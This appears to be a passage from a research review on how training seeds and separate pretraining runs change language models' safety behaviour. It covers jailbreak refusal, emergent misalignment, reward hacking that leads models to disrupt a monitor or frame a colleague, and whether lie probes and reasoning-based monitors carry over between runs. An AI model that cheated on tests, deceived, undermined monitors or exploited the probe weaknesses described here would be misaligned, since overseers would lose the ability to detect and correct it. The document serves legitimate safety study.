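Zhong and colleagues reported that, for BERT, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement than a new fine-tuning seed. In the refusal experiment, which jailbreaks worked depended considerably on the pretraining run and barely on the post-training seed. The two findings are compatible because the seeds control different things in each experiment and the researchers measured different things.

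The post-training seed in the refusal experiment may have less effect than BERT's fine-tuning seed because it sets only the order of the examples. BERT's seed usually also sets the starting weights of a new classifier.

The measures also differ in how much they change when a model is nearly undecided. Zhong and colleagues counted how often two models gave different labels, so a new fine-tuning seed could add disagreement just by slightly shifting a model that was close to even between two labels. Chang and colleagues estimated how often a model refuses each prompt, and the same slight shift barely affects the correlation between models' refusal rates.

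The type of test may matter as well. Zhong and colleagues used ordinary sentence pairs, but jailbreaks are more like the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, where the pretraining seed also had a clear effect.

The contrast between pretraining runs and post-training seeds is also weaker for overall failure rates than for individual jailbreaks. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in failure rates and the post-training seed for 19%, but this difference could be due to chance. A developer who wants to know how much the overall rate might vary should therefore repeat post-training too, even though this is unlikely to reveal many new weak points.

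### Could the judge have created the result?

WildGuard, the model that labelled the answers, often mislabelled refusals as compliance. This could make models with the same base model look more alike than they are. Such models often write nearly identical answers, so if WildGuard mislabels one, it will probably mislabel the other. Answers from models trained in separate runs differ more in wording, so those models would share fewer of these errors.

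To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves. Four models, two built on each of two base models, had each responded three times to 100 jailbreaks. The labellers didn't know which model had written an answer or how WildGuard had classified it. They settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with WildGuard's.

With the human labels, the average correlation was 0.635 for models with the same base model and 0.479 for models from separate runs. Both figures are lower than in the main experiment because they are based on only three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The difference of 0.156 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.036 to 0.294. On the same answers, WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203.

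The human labels therefore support the claim that sharing a pretraining run makes models more alike, but the size of the effect is uncertain. WildGuard may have exaggerated the difference, and the sample was too small to rule out a large exaggeration. One of the two labellers had also registered the experiment's prediction, and the final labels agreed with that person's more often than with the other's. This probably didn't create the result, since the labels each person assigned before any discussion showed a difference in the same direction (0.144 and 0.124).

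Chang and colleagues ran two other checks on all 150 models. In the first, Qwen3Guard labelled the answers, and the correlations were 0.987 with a shared base model, 0.842 for separate runs and 0.815 for different recipes. In the second, they counted only harmful answers as failures, because an answer can avoid refusing without giving harmful help, and the correlations were 0.986, 0.836 and 0.803. In both checks, the separate runs were somewhat more similar than in the main analysis, but the three correlations ranked in the same order.

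### Different safety data

All 150 models had learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so the pattern might have been specific to those examples. To check, Chang and colleagues replaced the roughly 111,000 examples with an equal number from other public collections, with the same number of refusals of harmful requests. They then post-trained the three base models of their main recipe again on the new mixture, with two seeds each.

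Models with the same base model were again more strongly correlated (0.966) than models from separate pretraining runs (0.788). The difference of 0.178 was almost the same as with the original safety data.

The researchers had predicted that two models with the same base model but different safety data would be more alike than two models from separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. Instead, the correlation was only 0.558 for models with the same base model, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating pretraining did.

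Almost all of the drop came from WildJailbreak, one of the two collections of jailbreaks, where the correlation was 0.390. On the other collection, from the HarmBench benchmark, it was 0.821. The original safety data included training prompts from WildJailbreak, and the replacement did not. Models may have learned to handle that style of jailbreak from those prompts, in which case removing them would mainly affect the WildJailbreak results.

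The average failure rate also changed, falling from 49% to 25% in the main recipe by WildGuard's labels, although the researchers had expected it to rise. A developer who keeps a base model but revises its safety data therefore can't assume that either the failure rate or the list of weak points will stay the same.

This experiment limits the claim that the run matters more than the recipe. The claim holds for changes to the pretraining text when post-training stays the same, but changes to the safety data, which is also part of the recipe, can outweigh the run. The run's influence was still detectable across the two safety datasets, since models that differed in both run and safety data had an even lower correlation, 0.470. All twelve profiles the researchers tried to match were closest to the correct run among the 75. However, the margins were narrow, and with only 50 prompts, matching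 succeeded 14% of the time.

### Small models from one family

The models in this experiment all share the same basic design, have at most a billion parameters, and were post-trained with variants of one procedure. The researchers left out the reinforcement learning that completes OLMo 2's post-training, because it adds no safety data. Another developer's procedure might make separate runs more alike, for example by training on many more refusals, or might amplify their differences.

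The models were also much less safe than a developer would normally want. Those trained with the main recipe failed to refuse between 22% and 30% of undisguised harmful requests, according to WildGuard's labels. With so many failures, runs can differ on many requests. Models that fail less often can differ on fewer, but these correlations don't show how much their failures would overlap.

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters to look for a trend with size. They had predicted that the advantage of sharing a base model would shrink as models grew. By WildGuard's labels, the advantage was 0.204 at 150 million, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, which partly fits the prediction. But by Qwen3Guard's labels, it grew from 0.112 to 0.140 to 0.147. The smallest models also failed on most jailbreaks, which left less variation to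 compare. These results don't justify a forecast for models hundreds of times larger.

Computing time is the main obstacle to a larger test. Pretraining a billion-parameter model again took about 745 processor-hours (four days on eight processors), while post-training one took about 30. The researchers cite an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models at about 15,000 hours each on older processors. Experiments on larger models that refuse have therefore mostly repeated only the later stages of training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, used two fine-tuning seeds on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the rate of unsafe answers changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

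## Safety behaviour when only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is repeated

When researchers keep one base model and repeat only the later training, safety scores usually move in the same direction with every seed, but by different amounts. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds could be compared on five measures. The rate of unsafe answers varied least between them, by at most 2.3 percentage points. Refusal of political requests differed by up to 4.1 points, and over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, differed by up to 8.0. These are the largest gaps at any point in training across three recipes, so the typical gap was smaller. Some of the rates were also close to zero, which left little room for variation.

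### Harmless fine-tuning with five seeds

Many companies fine-tune released models, which can weaken the models' refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the damage depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small released models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on each of two collections of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the 14,624 examples. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, whose starting values normally depend on the seed.

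The researchers then gave every checkpoint 440 harmful instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A checkpoint's harmfulness score is the share of instructions it carried out, according to a judge model.

Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful on both datasets. One run would have been enough to detect the increase, but not to measure it precisely. The largest gap between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 instructions.

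The true difference between those two runs could well be smaller than 9 points. Responses in this test were partly random, and each model answered each instruction only once. With 440 instructions and a score near 0.78, that randomness alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that upper limit, the highest and lowest scores from five tests of a single model would differ by about 4.6 points on average. The 9-point gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. The seed probably still contributed to the gap, since scores also varied between runs at temperature zero.

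Fraser and colleagues also tested individual checkpoints five times each. Scores generally varied more between tests for fine-tuned models than for the original models, so fine-tuning made even a single checkpoint harder to measure. This variation can be large on individual prompts. Chang and colleagues cite work by Larsen in which random sampling changed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts, on average.

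Variation between runs can also mislead researchers who compare two settings. Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped considerably, so someone who had trained only one model could have found the opposite.

Changing the data had a bigger effect than changing the seed. Llama was much less harmful when fine-tuned on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than on the original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, it was safer than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original harmless datasets weakened refusals for every seed of the two open models, but it made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini less harmful. The researchers attribute this difference to safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

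These are average scores, so they don't show whether two runs carried out the same harmful instructions.

### Checkpoints that match and then diverge

Developers often test a checkpoint and then train it further. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes checkpoints that had the same test results but responded differently to the same further training. The checkpoints came from different training data, so the experiment does not measure disagreement between seeds, but it shows that matching test scores can hide such a difference.

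The experiment began with an early checkpoint of a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Six copies of it continued pretraining, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, and safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All the copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards they scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions.

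The next stage was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The pairs were meant to make the model more helpful, but training on them also lowered refusal rates. The table shows the drop in refusal rate for two of the copies, in percentage points, with standard deviations across three seeds in brackets.

| Harmful requests from | Copy trained on web text | Copy trained on safety text |
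|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 (0.3) | 8.4 (0.2) |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 (1.5) | 27.8 (0.6) |
| XSTest | 51.9 (1.2) | 35.7 (0.6) |
| Average of the three | 32.2 (0.8) | 24.0 (0.1) |

Changing the seed changed the average loss by less than a point, while changing the earlier data changed it by 8.2 points. A refusal test before DPO did not reveal the effect of the earlier data, because the copy trained on safety text refused no more often than the other copy.

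The three seeds covered fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but apparently not the extra 500 million tokens of pretraining, so chance in that earlier stage might explain part of the gap between the copies. Two further results suggest that the data was the main cause. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. XSTest scores fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 when it came first. When the team repeated the original comparison with a Pythia model, the copy trained on web text again lost more refusal (25.3 points against 10.5), although those two copies matched less closely before DPO.

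Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues rewarded the two main copies only for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy trained on web text and by 6.1 in the other. The seed mattered more here than in DPO, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3 points. But the difference between the copies had a standard deviation of only 1.0, so seeds that reduced refusal more in one copy tended to do the same in the other.

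The effect faded when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining. After 504 billion tokens, the difference in refusal lost under DPO was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and after 4 trillion it was about half a point. The effect seems to depend on the final text's share of training. For a model that has already seen 4 trillion tokens, that text would have to be about 40 billion tokens long to make up 1% of training.

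A refusal test run before a further training stage is therefore weak evidence about the resulting model, even when two checkpoints pass with the same score. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the pretraining seed can produce a similar hidden difference.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has little to do with the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, gave harmful or power-hungry answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Developers train refusals directly, but emergent misalignment is a side effect, and the training examples do not specify how far it should spread. It is therefore a good behaviour to check for differences between seeds.

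In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The resulting models completed 240 sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). For example, when given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

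Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code. The subtraction removes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general. The table shows this difference for the six models in which it was statistically significant with at least one seed.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
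| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | 2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | 2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | 1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) |

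Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. The next three models in the table showed it with one seed. The sixth didn't show it, because its one significant result was an improvement in scores after training on insecure code. Of the six models not in the table, five had no significant result with either seed, and one had no result for the second seed.

Three models showed the effect with only one seed, but this does not establish that the seed decided the outcome, because nearly the same underlying effect can give a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with another. Llama-3.1-70B missed the usual 0.05 threshold by 0.001 with its first seed. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's two results differ by 0.95. Their *p*-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, and the difference could easily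 be noise in the test.

The same rough calculation is possible for the seven models with exact *p*-values for both seeds. The seeds clearly differ only for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose two results are 0.70 apart with a standard error of about 0.25. Schreiber and Goldstein classed it among the unaffected models, and its results are small with either seed on a scale from 0 to 10.

The seed had a more practical effect on *early stopping*, which Schreiber and Goldstein recommend as a remedy. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping in between can avoid the misalignment. The researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with the first seed, when the model had learned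 97% of the task, and step 12 with the second, when it had learned 75%. A developer who reused the first run's stopping point for the second would have stopped too late.

Truthfulness also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on insecure code significantly lowered truthfulness with both seeds in four models and with only one seed in five others. As before, the two seeds may have given similar results in some of those five, with only one passing the threshold for significance.

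Whether a model learned the task before it became less truthful sometimes depended on the seed. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B stayed truthful until it had learned 93% of the coding task, but with the other it became less truthful before making any measurable progress. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed a similar contrast. For both models, early stopping would have preserved truthfulness in one run but not in the other.

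Changes to the data or settings had larger and clearer effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. Their benchmark includes questions about safety and harm, so the medical advice was much closer than the code to what they tested. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model still learned nearly all of the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out one such property without changing the meaning of the examples, models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment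 and recovery.

Studies with one run per condition can't separate these influences from the effect of the seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets, with a single seed for each of the 104 combinations. It found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two studies used different models and datasets, which may explain the conflict, but chance differences between runs could also have obscured a relationship with size. The researchers acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates leave out variation between runs. Deception did increase particularly consistently across models.

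### Cheating on programming tests

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance because the model learns from answers it samples itself. An early lucky answer can therefore influence what it tries next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

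In one experiment, researchers first trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described three ways to make a program appear to pass its tests. After a short stage of instruction tuning, they gave the models programming problems on which these tricks worked and rewarded them for passing. They ran only this last stage twice per model, with a different seed each time. Both Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, learned to cheat with both seeds. Neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models learned to cheat with either seed. The result therefore differed between models but not between the two seeds for any model.

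The cheating models' other behaviour was less consistent. The researchers gave them two sets of questions about their views and goals, and two scenarios to test whether they would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. A strict judge counted only clearly malicious behaviour as misaligned. The table also includes an accidental setting in which the instructions during reinforcement learning described the tricks and told the model not to use them.

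| Model and setting | Seed | Overall | Betley and colleagues' questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
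| Olmo 7B, documents and instructions | 1 | 10.1% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2% | 44% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and instructions | 2 | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |

In the first pair, the overall rates are less than three percentage points apart, but the rates for framing a colleague are 26 points apart. The second seed did worse on the other three tests, which offsets much of this difference in the overall rates. Both overall rates are also too low. Each equals the sum of the four test rates divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers had dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four gives about 19% and 15%.

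The scenario rates are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 answers per scenario. If so, the 26-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain it. The same is true of the 27-point gap in the third pair. The 10-point gap for the 32-billion-parameter model is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

The third pair also shows that the first seed isn't consistently worse. The first run was more likely to frame a colleague when the model had only the documents, but less likely when it also had the instructions.

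These pairs show that a single run can be badly unrepresentative on one scenario, but not how much runs usually vary. The rates of 65% and 39% give an estimated standard deviation of 18 points, but with only two runs, the true value might be less than half that or far larger. Golechha and colleagues also chose most checkpoints by hand, soon after cheating peaked, so some of the difference may come from the timing of the checkpoints.

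*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies a related question with more seeds. Africa and Mani deliberately gave each of 108 models one of four faults, including emergent misalignment and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Models with up to 20 billion parameters had five seeds each, and the 70-billion-parameter models had one. They then trained the models to be more consistent with themselves and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

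Whether training reduced a fault depended mainly on which fault it was. The two most effective methods reduced emergent misalignment in 74% to 76% of runs, and two methods reduced cheating in 80%. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Even the more reliable reductions failed to appear in about a fifth to a quarter of runs. These figures combine different models and seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

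Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the initial training hadn't produced the intended fault. This makes sense for their question, but whether a fault appears at all can differ between seeds, so their results don't show how reliably the same recipe produces a misaligned model.

### Whether stated reasoning affects the action

Some developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This monitoring is useful only if the reasoning influences the action. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured that influence in Qwen3-8B and found that it changed sign between training runs.

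In their task, the model reads part of a group conversation, reasons about it, and decides whether to speak or stay silent. To see whether the decision depends on the reasoning, one could cut the reasoning short and count how often the decision changes. But a model may change its decision just because the interruption is unusual. Mendi and Bent therefore made two altered versions of each case. One kept the first half of the reasoning, and the other replaced the reasoning with neutral filler. Their measure is

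*G* = *F* − *H*,

where *F* is the share of decisions that change with the filler and *H* is the share that change when the model keeps half its reasoning. If *G* is positive, the first half of the reasoning helps the model reach its original decision. In the original model, 40.3% of decisions changed with the filler and 27.7% with half the reasoning, so *G* was 12.6 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with two rewards and three seeds for each. One reward was for correct decisions only. The other added a bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision.

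| Reward | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence on reasoning | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

With the simpler reward, the second run gave a negative result, since half of the model's own reasoning moved it away from its original decision more often than filler did. Someone who audited only that run would have concluded that the reasoning did not help to determine the action, whereas auditing only the third run would have led them to conclude that it did.

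Neither of them would have seen the problem from statistical tests on the individual runs. All six results were significant, with *p*-values of 0.02 or less, because each test accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for differences between training runs.

Three runs per reward are too few to tell whether the bonus helped. The second reward averaged 8.4 points in the table and the first averaged 2.9, but the difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of about 5.5 when each run counts as one observation, as Mendi and Bent recommend. The original model's 12.6 points is higher than any of the six results, so there is no sign that the bonus made the model depend more on its reasoning than it did before training.

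This experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model and one narrow task. Mendi and Bent also found that replacing the reasoning with filler changed two in five of the task's decisions, so the decisions were easy to disturb. The difference between two such rates may vary more between runs than a refusal rate does.

### Different training schedules with similar results

The strongest evidence against wide variation in emergent misalignment comes from an experiment that changed the training settings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn a narrow harmful task equally well without becoming so broadly misaligned. If training has many solutions with equal loss but different behaviour, as underspecification suggests, some runs should reach a solution with less misalignment.

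The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using different *learning-rate schedules*, which set the size of the weight adjustments at each point in training. The rate declined smoothly in some runs, restarted in others, and repeatedly rose and fell in the rest. They hoped that varying the schedule would push the model towards different solutions.

They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest score gap in these pairs, on a 0 to 100 scale, depended heavily on the number of test questions.

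| Questions and score | 24 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions, alignment | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| General user questions, harmlessness | 18.8 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| Harmfulness benchmark, alignment | 14.4 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 (320 questions) |
| Harmfulness benchmark, harmlessness | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.1 (320 questions) |

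Some schedules seem much safer than others when tested on 24 questions, but with 200 or more, the biggest advantage is at most about four points, even though it is the maximum over all pairs. Zhang and colleagues found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at a similar or lower loss. On the full harmfulness benchmark, training loss alone predicted the alignment score well, with a correlation of 0.84. Runs that had learned the financial task more thoroughly were more misaligned.

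Random sampling probably explains only a small part of a 15-point gap between runs, because the model answered every question 50 or 100 times. More likely, the runs responded differently to particular questions, and the gaps shrank on larger sets of questions because those differences cancelled out, as they did for Jordan's image classifiers.

The starting model may be one reason the averages were so similar. In related experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only the model's internal activations before the harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Runs that begin from the same model share this influence, whatever their seed or schedule.

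The experiment is limited as evidence about seeds because it did not deliberately vary the seed and used only one model, one harmful dataset and LoRA. Changing the schedule may also not be an effective way to reach a different solution, and the researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same one. Still, they changed the schedule to try to make the runs differ, and the average results hardly moved.

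These results may differ from the AISI replication partly because of what the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues averaged over hundreds of varied questions, whereas the rate for framing a colleague comes from a single scenario. Schreiber and Goldstein's benchmark is also broad, with 240 sentences in eight categories, and most of its differences between seeds were too small to distinguish from noise.

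## Honesty probes and other internal measurements across runs

When a model lies well, its answers look honest, so some honesty tests use a probe to read its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Another training run with the same recipe could produce a model that is equally honest but represents lying differently, and the probe built for the first model would then fail on the second.

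### How a lie probe works

A probe needs labelled examples. In one experiment in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that contained a fact, followed by a question about it. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly or deceptively, and this instruction served as the label. Others only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived.

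For each example *x*, researchers record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of several thousand numbers, *h*(*x*). A linear probe converts this list into a score,

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*,

by multiplying each number by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant *b*. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, rescales the activations and then minimises

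(1/*N*) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−*y*ᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ))),

where *y*ᵢ is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This loss is small when falsehoods have high scores and other statements have low ones. A simpler method takes the average activation for lies, subtracts the average for honest answers, and uses the difference as *w*. With both methods, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

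The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, ranking every lie above every honest answer gives 1, and the reverse gives 0. The AUC depends only on the ranking, but a working monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If all scores are two points lower on a new model, the AUC stays the same, but the old threshold may no longer catch any lies.

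### Reuse, retraining and repeatability

When researchers report that a probe "transfers" or is "stable across seeds", they may have tested any of three things:

- *Reuse*: whether a probe trained on one run works unchanged on another run's activations.
- *Retraining*: whether the same method produces a working probe when researchers repeat it on the other run.
- *Repeatability*: whether probes trained again on the same model give the same answers.

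Repeatability involves only one language model. Many probe studies that report several seeds test only repeatability, because their seeds change how the probe is fitted or how the examples are divided.

A developer who can retrain the probe on the new model doesn't need the old probe to work there. But retraining requires labelled lies and honest answers from the new model, and the developer then has to check the new probe separately.

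### Why a direction can change while the mechanism stays the same

Researchers often compare two directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two runs can work the same way even when the cosine between their directions is near zero, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and the second measures how formal the text is. The lie probe is then *w* = (1, 0). Suppose a second run computes the same things but with the pair of activations rotated by a quarter turn, so that (*a*, *c*) becomes (−*c*, *a*). Its later layers are rotated to match, so its answers are identical.

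In the second run, the direction for lying is (0, 1), so its cosine with the first run's direction is zero. The old probe still uses the first number, but that number now measures formality (with the sign reversed). If formality is unrelated to lying, the probe's AUC falls to 0.5. If the rotation were a half turn instead of a quarter turn, the old probe would classify every lie as an honest answer. Retraining would give a perfect probe in both cases.

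Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and almost any two unrelated directions in such a space are close to perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero between directions from separately trained models whether the runs share a mechanism in rotated form or have different mechanisms.

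### Refusal directions in separate pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of safety-related directions across pretraining runs, looking at refusal. They used twelve models from their main recipe, with four post-training seeds for each of three pretraining runs. They defined a model's *refusal direction* as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at one layer and one position in the text.

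The mean cosine was 0.947 between models that shared a pretraining run and −0.021 between models from separate runs. No pair from separate runs had an absolute cosine above 0.046. Aligning the activation spaces of two runs restored much of the correspondence, so the near-zero cosines mostly don't indicate unrelated mechanisms.

Chang and colleagues also compared the runs without aligning them. They measured how far each jailbreak prompt's activation lay along each model's own refusal direction, then correlated these measurements between models. The correlation averaged between 0.93 and 0.98 for models with the same base model, depending on the base, and between 0.42 and 0.67 for separate runs, depending on the pair of runs.

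Retraining the measurement for each model gave mixed results. It worked in all twelve models, in that prompts with higher readings got past the model less often. But a prompt's reading in one run only moderately predicted its reading in another. The measurement itself was highly repeatable, since estimating a model's direction from two separate halves of the instructions gave almost identical readings.

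How much the runs seem to differ depends on where in the network the researchers measure. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.40 when they used the same layer and position for all models, but by only 0.10 when they chose the layer and position separately for each model. In the second case, however, some comparisons involved different positions in the text.

If a prompt had a higher internal reading in one run than in another, the first run also tended to refuse it more often. Chang and colleagues tested this on 72 pairs of models from the other 24 recipes, at a layer and position they had chosen beforehand. The differences in readings had a corrected correlation of 0.58 with the differences in refusal, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in those differences.

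### Steering vectors across nine seeds

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The main evidence comes from nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, each pretrained with a different seed.

McCann used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few *features* in a large dictionary, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. Explained variance measures how well it does this, with 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for always guessing the average activation. An autoencoder trained on one copy had an average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, depending on the layer, and was below 0 in most layers. After McCann rotated the other copies' activations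 to fit, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Individual features matched less well. Before rotation, a feature's activity in one copy had almost no correlation with its activity in another, and after rotation the average correlation was still only 0.25 to 0.44. Reconstruction quality depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it can be high even when a less prominent direction matches poorly. A lie probe relies on a single direction, which may not be prominent.

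McCann also tested *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards, for example, positive sentiment. Three vectors built on one copy changed the other copies' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as that copy's own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, attributes it to the rotation, and proposes rotating the vector first. The Pythia steering results are for unrotated vectors only.

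Chang and colleagues did not find this inversion. When they intervened on models using an unaligned refusal direction from another run, the non-refusal rate on undisguised harmful requests changed by less than two percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others.

The two results may not conflict. McCann measured the effect by KL divergence, which measures how much the output changes but not whether it changes in the intended way or the opposite way. A vector that represents nothing in a model can still disrupt its output, which would register as a large effect. Chang and colleagues measured refusal specifically, used a different kind of intervention that adds nothing to the activations, and tested models about fourteen times larger. In both experiments, a direction from one pretraining run did not have its original effect in another run without alignment.

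### Is rotation the whole difference?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether probes that detect a text's topic in one small model also work on a model trained from another seed. They performed at chance in all six pairs tested. Rotating the activations to align the two models recovered only about half of the lost performance. A more flexible map, fitted without labels to both models' activations on the same inputs, restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases tested. Separate runs may therefore contain the same information in forms that differ by more than a rotation.

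Measures that ignore rotation can make runs look very similar. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each model's layers were to one another and found that the resulting patterns correlated at about 0.99 across three seeds. The models were therefore organised alike overall, but a single safety-related direction could differ between seeds without noticeably changing such a broad measure.

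### Probes on models that share a base

Probes transfer much better between models that share a pretraining run. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the original set of prompts and 0.053 on an independent set.

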